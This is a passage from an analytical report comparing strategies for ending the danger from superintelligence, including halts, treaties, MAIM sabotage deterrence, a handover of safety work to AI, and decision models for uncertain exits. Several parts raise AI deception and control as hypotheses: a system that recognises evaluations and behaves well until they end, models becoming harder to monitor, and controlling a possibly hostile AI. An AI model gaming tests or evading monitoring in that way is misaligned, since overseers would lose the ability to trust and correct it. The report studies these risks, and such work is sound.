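
If safety research makes steady progress, a halt of several decades can make sense to people with widely different estimates of the danger. A halt of centuries makes sense only if the danger is high and research is slow. If research is slow but the starting risk is 10%, the best wait is short because each extra year reduces the risk so little.

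The halt might slow alignment research. People who prefer a gradual build-up object that it would deny researchers stronger systems to study and to use as assistants. If it reduced safety progress from 10% a year to 1%, someone who started from a 99% risk would have to wait 239 years instead of 46. Scher and colleagues answer that more capable systems would be better at solving alignment, but building them would increase the risk of losing control. That is a good reply for someone who thinks the next few generations of AI could be fatal, but it doesn't show that research would go quickly without stronger systems. Barnett and Scher suggest that people might also use the time to enhance human intelligence or to develop whole brain emulation, which is running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer.

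An agreement with a 2% annual chance of collapse would have about a 39% chance of lasting 46 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 239. Barnett and Scher want the halt to survive changes of government better than the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which the United States left after three years. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement may not last as long as it needs to. If leaders suspected that a secret project was close to superintelligence, they might have to choose between keeping to the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

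A halt could also help governments become more authoritarian, since it involves monitoring computers and tracking researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, one to ten people might control superintelligence. This is a strong argument against continuing the present race, but a weaker one against slower, regulated development. The risk of abuse also grows with every decade that the monitoring continues.

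### Do Yudkowsky and Soares want a permanent ban?

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. As Bostrom reads them, they want a ban with no time limit but expect people to build superintelligence eventually.

Their own words mostly support this reading. The book warns about AI built "using anything remotely like current techniques". *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, commits countries to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions". They also want people to become more intelligent before trying to align AGI, which would be odd if they thought nobody should ever try. But the treaty's preamble doesn't specify which conditions would have to change, so the ban would continue by default until governments agreed that conditions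 had changed enough.

Until then, governments would have to enforce it. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the same website, argues that even if most countries understood the danger, a few might be reckless enough to proceed, so a treaty would need real monitoring and strict enforcement. Yudkowsky and Soares may hope that the danger will eventually end, but a government that signed the treaty would be committing to it with no end date.

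A reviewer for Lawfare objects that the book leaves three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. In the table above, a 10% risk is enough to justify waiting 10 to 23 years, but not centuries. A very long ban is justified only if the book's more pessimistic answers to the three questions are right.

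### ControlAI's three phases

A Narrow Path, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, has three phases. In the first, countries would pass laws and create institutions to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they would build international oversight strong enough to survive rivalry between governments and attempts by rogue developers. They would move to the final phase, which ControlAI calls "flourishing", only once that oversight was in place.

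Twenty years might not be long enough. If deploying superintelligence today would carry a 50% risk, 20 years of research would lower it to about 6% by cutting the remaining risk 10% a year, but only to about 41% by cutting it 1% a year. ControlAI's second phase addresses this with durable oversight, which could keep the restrictions in place for longer. The final phase then depends on that oversight never collapsing, so A Narrow Path describes something closer to permanent vigilance than to a journey with an end.

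In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, ControlAI founder Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. That is true of a country that expects to lose control of it, but a government that expected to keep control, or feared a rival more than it feared AI, might still be tempted to break the treaty.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

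In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, in which AI development continues but much more slowly. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), co-author Thomas Larsen wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the plan as a year-by-year story running to 2040, in which the United States makes only good choices while other countries sometimes try to thwart it. The AI Futures Project intends the plan as a minimum standard for policy.

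Whether this reduces the risk depends on how dangerous speed itself is. Suppose a one-year sprint to superintelligence carries a 50% risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, spreading the same progress over ten years reduces the risk to about 20% if ζ is 1.5 and leaves it at 50% if ζ is 1. If ζ is 0.5, so that most of the danger comes from time spent with powerful systems, the risk rises to 89%. These figures leave out any safety work that the extra time makes possible, which is the main reason Larsen and his co-authors want more time.

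Supporters of a halt doubt that the extra years would help enough, because they expect any AI that could do the hardest safety research to be too dangerous to use. Supporters of a gradual build-up reply that developers could stop if that proved true, and fall back on enhancing human intelligence. They also think a halt of several decades would probably break down, as it often has in their war games.

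The two proposals still have much in common. Both need an agreement between the United States and China, monitoring of chips, and a body that can decide when it is safe to go further. If the body running MIRI's halt began to approve new systems, it would be carrying out something close to Plan A. People who disagree about the right speed could therefore work together on most of what the proposals require.

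### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work. They argue that militaries want many of the capabilities it would forbid, and that countries would cheat if nobody could inspect or punish them. This objection only partly applies to MIRI's proposed halt, which includes inspections and the threat of force.

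Hendrycks and colleagues propose relying on fear of sabotage instead. If a country seemed close to dominating the world with AI, or to losing control of it, its rivals would try to disable the project. They might begin by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on its cooling or power systems, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Knowing this, no country would make the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

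They believe this standoff already exists but needs maintenance. Governments would have to explain which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities and stop chips from reaching terrorists. Governments should also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in a 1972 treaty to limit missile defences. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

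Hendrycks and colleagues write that the MAIM standoff is "not meant to persist for decades", despite the maintenance it requires. Countries that want the benefits of more capable AI have a reason to let rivals inspect their projects, and inspections could gradually make sabotage unnecessary.

This timetable is hard to reconcile with the safety standard they recommend. They want the tolerated risk of losing control to stay close to three in a million, the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. If the risk is 20% today and research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, reaching that standard would take more than a century. Reaching it in 20 years would require cuts of 43% a year. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe control over self-improving AI as a continual process, more like steering a large institution than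 solving a puzzle, so vigilance would continue in another form even if the standoff ended.

Sabotage may also become harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend dangerously on the threat of ballistic attack alone, making it unstable. Barnett and Scher add that each side would strengthen its defences over time, and methods already used would be easier to block, so repeated sabotage might eventually become impossible. For sabotage to remain an option, security would have to stop terrorists but not a rival government.

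Hendrycks and colleagues expect fortification to fail because an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. This argument addresses the worry about bunkers better than the worry about software defences. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries could make the standoff more stable by allowing closer monitoring and dismantling some data centres and chip factories, so that a secret project would take longer to succeed. They note that the result would look much like their Off Switch.

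### Waystations

Some strategists aim for a condition safer than the present one without claiming that it would end the danger. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such conditions "waystations". He particularly emphasises using AI systems to make other systems safer, to judge how dangerous they are, and to help people restrain development when the danger is too great. William MacAskill of Forethought, a research organisation studying the transition to advanced AI, uses the word "viatopia" for a society on course for an excellent future without having decided what that future should be. Such a society would keep the risk of catastrophe low and preserve a wide range of moral views.

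Neither idea has a fixed duration. People would move on when they understood the remaining problems well enough, which is also what MIRI wanted from the stable period in its 2017 plan. A waystation helps only if people can stay there as long as they need, so someone has to stop a careless developer from leaving early or a powerful group from choosing everyone's destination. A defender of waystations can fairly reply that this is easier than designing a permanent settlement now, and that a mistake made at a waystation can still be corrected. But until people moved on, guarding the waystation would be as demanding as in any plan for permanent vigilance.

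### Handing safety work to AI

Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research has suggested that developers could build AI systems that do safety research at least as well as people and are at least as trustworthy, and let those systems align their successors. The developers then wouldn't have to work out how to align superintelligence themselves. OpenAI's planned automated researcher could be a step towards building such systems.

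Barnett and Scher describe a sequence of safety cases that could lead to such a handover. Developers first show that a system is too weak to do serious harm, and later that their controls would contain it even if it tried. Then they need evidence that it wouldn't try, and finally enough confidence to defer to its judgement. Redwood is best known for its work on the second stage, in which developers get useful work from an AI that might be hostile by monitoring it and limiting what it can do.

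Scher and colleagues doubt that the plan would work, because early AGI might not be able to solve alignment for superintelligence quickly, and developers might be unable to align or control it. Supporters of a handover can reply that the first systems to take over need only match the best human researchers, so people could still test them on work that people understand. Each generation would then only have to align a successor slightly more capable than itself.

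Small chances of failure could still add up. If each generation had a 99% chance of aligning the next one properly, the chance of ten successes in a row would be about 90%. At 95%, it would be about 60%. The argument for a handover is much stronger if each generation is better than the last at aligning its successor.

The handover could happen within a few years, which makes it one of the quickest proposed endings. It would end the need for human safety researchers, but the AI systems would still have to guard against unsafe AI built by others.

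The table compares the proposals. The durations for a national project and a handover are inferences from how the plans would work.

| Proposal | How it works | Expected duration | Condition for moving on | Main weakness | What may have to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | Limits on training and research, with inspections | Years to centuries | Proven alignment methods and controls on misuse | May collapse or slow safety research | Monitoring of later development |
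| Yudkowsky and Soares's ban | A treaty with strict enforcement | No time limit | Changed conditions, not defined | A very long ban needs very pessimistic assumptions | Enforcement until governments lift it |
| A Narrow Path | A ban, then lasting international oversight | At least 20 years | Stable oversight | Governments may be tempted to cheat | The oversight |
| Plan A | Much slower development | About a decade | Evidence that the next step is safe | Useful AI may already be dangerous | Not settled |
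| US national project | A decisive American advantage | A few years | Control over rival projects | War, misalignment or tyranny | Surveillance of other countries |
| Light touch | Private development, with three possible endings | Not stated | Depends on the ending | Relies on alignment being fairly easy | Defence or mutual monitoring |
| MAIM | Threats to sabotage dangerous projects | Less than decades | Inspections that rivals trust | Sabotage may stop working | Control of self-improving AI |
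| Waystations | A safer intermediate condition | Not fixed | Better understanding of what remains | Someone may leave early | Protection of the waystation |
| Handover to AI | Trusted AI takes over safety research | A few years | AI at least as trustworthy as people | Errors may build up over generations | Vigilance by AI, perhaps checked by people |

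## What should one do without knowing whether the danger will end?

Most people who make decisions about AI can't be sure whether a proposed way to end the danger would work. A treaty might collapse after twenty years, or a superintelligence that protected humanity from other AI systems might leave some unforeseen danger in place. Decision-makers can still choose sensibly if they assign probabilities to the danger ending and to it never ending.

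### The risk worth taking for an uncertain exit

Let q be the credence that the exit is real, meaning that it would reduce the hazard to zero permanently. Attempting the exit carries a one-time risk p of extinction. If humanity survives but the exit is false, the old hazard h continues. Binder's and Bostrom's models don't include this doubt, so the calculation below is original to this report.

If nobody attempts the exit, the chance of surviving T years is S = e^(−hT). If someone does, it is

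(1 − p) × [q + (1 − q)S],

because humanity must survive the attempt, and then either the exit is real or the old hazard has to spare everyone until year T. The attempt improves the chance of survival if

p < q(1 − S)/[q + (1 − q)S].

With a hazard of 0.1% a year and a horizon of 100 years, S is about 90.5%. The acceptable risk is then roughly proportional to one's probability that the exit is real. It is 9.5% for someone who is certain of the exit, 5% for someone who gives it a 50% chance, and 1% for someone who gives it a 10% chance.

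| Credence that the exit is real | Acceptable risk, 100 years | 1,000 years | 100 years, if a false exit doubles the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.5% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 8.6% | 61% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 46% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 15% | None |

The last column describes people who dismantle their old safeguards because they believe the danger is over. If dismantling them doubles the hazard when they are wrong, they need a credence of about 48% before any risk is worth taking, and about 85% if it multiplies the hazard by ten.

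The acceptable risk also rises with the horizon. With no horizon, it approaches 100% for any credence above zero, so even an exit with a one-in-a-million chance of working would seem worth trying. As in Binder's model, this calculation includes only whether humanity reaches safety, and it assumes that nobody will ever find a better exit.

All these limits apply only if people must accept the offer now or never. If they can wait while research cuts the risk by 10% a year, as in Binder's model, then for credences of 100%, 50% and 10%, the limits for the 100-year horizon fall to about 1%, 0.5% and 0.1% respectively. If the risk starts at 20%, the corresponding best waits are about 30, 37 and 53 years.

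### Which mistake is worse?

People can plan for an exit that never comes, or plan for permanent danger when an exit was available. The next table shows the chance of surviving a century in each case, assuming the exit carries a 5% risk and the hazard is otherwise 0.1% a year.

| | Exit is real | Exit is false | Exit is false and its failure doubles the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt it | 95.0% | 86.0% | 77.8% |
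| Don't attempt it | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

If a false exit leaves the hazard unchanged, trusting it is about as bad as never taking a real one, and each mistake loses about 4.5 percentage points. If people also dismantle their safeguards, trusting a false exit loses almost 13 points, and they should attempt an exit only if their credence that it is real is above 74%. Over a thousand years, never taking a real exit becomes the worse mistake. It would lose 58 points, while trusting a false one that left the hazard unchanged would lose only about two.

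But people who miss an exit can often take it later, whereas they can't undo an extinction caused by an attempt that was never going to help. In this example, postponing a real exit by ten years loses slightly less than one percentage point. The loss is large only if the exit closes in the meantime, for instance because the careful developer loses its lead.

The campaign against malaria shows that wrongly concluding a danger has ended can also undo what safeguards have achieved. The World Health Organization launched a global eradication programme in 1955, and Sri Lanka reduced its cases to 17 in 1963. The country then cut back its spraying, and by 1969 it had about half a million cases a year. Governments that relaxed AI safeguards too early would also lose some of the public's trust.

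Planning for permanent danger can waste effort in a different way. A funder who spreads a budget evenly over a century will spend only 5% of it in the next five years, even if those years turn out to be the decisive period. Thorstad's calculation shows how much could be lost as a result.

### Option value

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open. Economists developed one version, quasi-option value, to study decisions such as whether to build on wilderness that nobody could restore. The classic treatment is Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if people are uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and they have a chance to learn more.

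Suppose the exit in the last table has an even chance of being real, and ten years of research would show whether it is. Attempting it now and never attempting it both give about a 90.5% chance of surviving the century. Waiting for the answer, and attempting the exit only if it is real, gives 92.3%. At this hazard, waiting up to 49 years for a definite answer would be worthwhile.

If the hazard is 1% a year, acting now gives a 65% chance of surviving the century, while waiting ten years to learn whether the danger will end gives 61%. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the answer comes within about two years. Learning still has some value, because someone who had to wait ten years anyway would have a chance of survival about one percentage point higher with the answer than without it. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of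 learning while one waits from the net value of waiting. People who argue for delay because "option value is positive" are often referring to the value of learning, but their argument requires the net value of waiting to be positive.

The example also assumes that people will learn the answer by waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information comes with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. The assumption is only partly true for AI. Researchers can learn a lot from existing systems, but they may discover some problems only by building stronger ones.

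A small trial can sometimes provide the missing information. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies adopting AI. In its model, a firm that runs a limited pilot learns something and can still choose to deploy fully later, while a firm that only waits learns nothing about its own operations. The paper also cites a warning that a staged decision is a real option only if the downside is bounded and a meaningful choice remains at the end. A pilot of a customer-service system meets these conditions, but a pilot of a superintelligence that could escape does not.

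*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that reversibility is a matter of degree. A regulator can later withdraw a licence, a company can stop serving a model but can't erase what others have learned from it, and an open release can't be undone. Other things being equal, someone who doesn't know whether the danger will end should prefer the steps that are easiest to undo.

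People must also be able to use the option they have kept. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes this point about a different question, whether humanity should survive now and decide later if its future is worth having. It argues that in the worst futures, people would probably lack the ability or motivation to make that decision well. Likewise, if a false exit put a tyrant in charge, citizens' right to review the arrangement after ten years would probably be worthless.

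### Staged commitments

One way to keep options open is to advance in stages and promise to take each step only if stated conditions hold. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives this idea some theoretical support. In its model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and people learn which by irreversibly scaling it up and by letting time pass. The company in charge either captures an outsized share of the gains or ignores some of the harm, and it may know more than the regulator.

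Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period, adjusted as evidence comes in, gives the best worst-case result. A company that goes slower than the cap does so because it values being able to stop, which benefits society too. Among the rules that do equally well in the worst case, the cap is the only one that a regulator would never have reason to abandon partway. This matters if the danger lasts a long time, because later officials aren't bound by their predecessors' promises. But the model assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set it and how to monitor it.

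A regulator can promise too much even when its commitment is staged. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* tentatively proposes ways to slow development, including a limit on each company's monthly risk, as judged by outside assessors. Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both a risk limit and a maximum delay. In his scenario, the limit is about 5% a month for all companies together, and no milestone may arrive more than a year late. The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. If it is half as productive as assumed, a rule that slows development to stay under the limit causes a 25-month delay.

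Anyone who commits to both a risk limit and a date for ending the delay should therefore specify which takes priority. Bad news about safety research will lengthen the delay if the risk limit takes priority, and increase the danger if the date does. Someone who thinks ending the delay while the danger remains is worse than waiting too long should let the date slip, unless a rival would use the extra time to do something more dangerous.

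The details of a condition can also make it useless. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed American framework that would require a government centre to evaluate frontier models before release. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. Such a condition would mostly test whether the centre had enough staff to finish on time. It would be safer to treat an unfinished evaluation as a refusal, and to fund the evaluators well enough that this rarely happens.

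### Sunset and renewal clauses

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. This is useful if the danger might end, because the rule is less likely to outlive its purpose, but it also lets a safeguard lapse without anyone having judged that the danger is over. In July 2023, American rules requiring high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorism expired because Congress failed to renew them, although the House of Representatives had voted almost unanimously to do so. If a safeguard needs renewal every five years and each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, the safeguard has only a 66% chance of lasting more than 20 years.

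Whether a measure expires or continues by default should depend on which mistake is harder to correct, ending it too early or keeping it too long. Emergency powers that officials might abuse should expire unless legislators renew them. Inspections and incident reporting do little harm if they last too long, so they should continue unless someone shows that they are no longer needed. They should be reviewed at fixed intervals so that critics can make that case.

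How a limit ends also matters, because computing power keeps growing during a pause and developers can advance faster afterward. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause at the start delays the most advanced system by only about five months. Whether this catch-up adds to the risk depends on how dangerous rapid progress itself is. Legislators who can't tell could raise the limit in steps over a year or two instead of removing it overnight.

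### A portfolio of strategies

Governments and funders can also back several strategies at once. There is a good case for this when a measure helps whether or not the danger ends. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that governments invest in technical expertise, evaluation and monitoring, because these are useful in many scenarios and experts may keep disagreeing until events settle the question. It also warns that many preparations may not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right.

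Gan's results suggest that some ways of slowing down are better hedges than others. He tested several rules in ten versions of his scenario, including one in which the danger continues after the most advanced system arrives. An early one-year pause that moved computing power into safety research lowered the chance of catastrophe in every version, by between 21 and 68 percentage points. Making developers use older models for their research changed that chance by anything from a 36-point fall to a 12-point rise. These numbers depend on a forecasting group's judgement that full speed carries a 75% risk, but the early pause's consistent benefit counts in its favour for anyone unsure whether the danger will end.

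Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should now build the ability to regulate AI but not yet regulate it heavily. They want reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, channels for sharing information between allied governments, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Building this capacity takes years, so governments can't wait for the danger to become obvious. Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on it, because even a 5% chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would justify the cost.

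This is a sound argument for building capacity but a weaker one for holding back on rules. Regulatory capacity preserves the government's options, but companies meanwhile keep making choices that nobody can reverse. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough if transformative AI is close and serious risks are appearing. Because the first clear sign of danger could be a catastrophe, governments would need to decide in advance what lesser sign would make them act.

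The think tank IFP recommends something similar for diplomacy. It wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify an agreement. That work would be wasted if the two countries never reached an agreement, but without that preparation they might be unable to act even if both wanted to.

A portfolio offers less protection if its strategies all depend on the same thing. Three independent strategies with a 30% chance of success each would give a 66% chance that at least one works. If all three needed the same agreement between the United States and China, and that agreement had a 40% chance of happening, the chance that at least one works would be at most 40%. Strategies can also undermine each other, as when preparing to shut down rivals by force frightens the governments whose cooperation another strategy needs. And although a funder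 can divide a budget among strategies, some decisions are all or nothing, such as whether to launch a superintelligence.

### What evidence should change the credence?

A decade without a catastrophe should barely raise one's credence that the danger has ended. If the risk would otherwise be 0.1% a year, a 10% credence should rise to only 10.1%. Useful evidence has to be much more likely if the danger has ended than if it hasn't.

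One possible sign that the danger will end is that safety methods keep working on stronger systems without major repairs. Suppose this would happen with 90% of new generations if alignment research were on course to end the danger, and with 60% if it weren't. Someone who began 10% confident that it was on course would be 46% confident after five successes in a row, and 17% confident if the methods then failed on the sixth generation. But the test is useless if a system can recognise it and behave well until it is over, because a dangerous system would then pass as often as a safe one.

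Evidence that defenders can beat attackers cheaply should also raise q. Regulators could test this on a small scale by relaxing one safeguard for a few low-risk systems and watching whether incidents increase. q should fall if each generation of AI needs new safeguards, or if the cost of building dangerous systems drops faster than defences improve. OpenAI's report that models have become harder to monitor as they grow more capable is some evidence for a lower q.

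Smallpox is a good example of checking that a danger has ended before dropping the safeguards against it. The last natural case was in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, after independent commissions had reviewed countries' records and at least two years of searching had found no new cases. Countries could then stop routine vaccination. If the commissions had been wrong, doctors could have started vaccinating again, but people might have no chance to restore safeguards on AI if one escaped after they were removed.

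### When the judge gains from haste

The people best placed to judge whether a plan would end the danger are often those who want to carry it out. A developer that expects to profit from a superintelligence, or a government that hopes to win a race, has a motive to believe that its plan will make everyone safe. Even without lying, they may examine bad results more closely than good ones, or stop testing once they get the answer they want.

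The economics paper *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* shows that private decision-makers in its model invest more in irreversible projects than is best for society. An AI company deciding when to launch is in a similar position.

A biased judge's assurance that the danger has ended is weak evidence. Suppose a developer would declare the danger over 95% of the time when it was, and 60% of the time when it wasn't. Its declaration should raise an outsider's credence that the danger is over from 20% to only 28%. If an independent evaluator were just as likely to recognize a real end to the danger, but would wrongly declare one only 10% of the time, its declaration should raise that credence to 70%. A developer's admission that its safeguards are failing deserves more weight than its reassurances, because the admission is against its interests.

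In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI says that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to any one lab, company or special interest group. The same should apply to deciding that the danger is over. AI companies are biased towards saying it is, while regulators and safety organisations, whose jobs and funding depend on the danger, are biased towards saying it continues. Both sides would be easier to trust if they agreed on the tests before seeing the results, and if the people who ran the tests were paid the same whatever they found.
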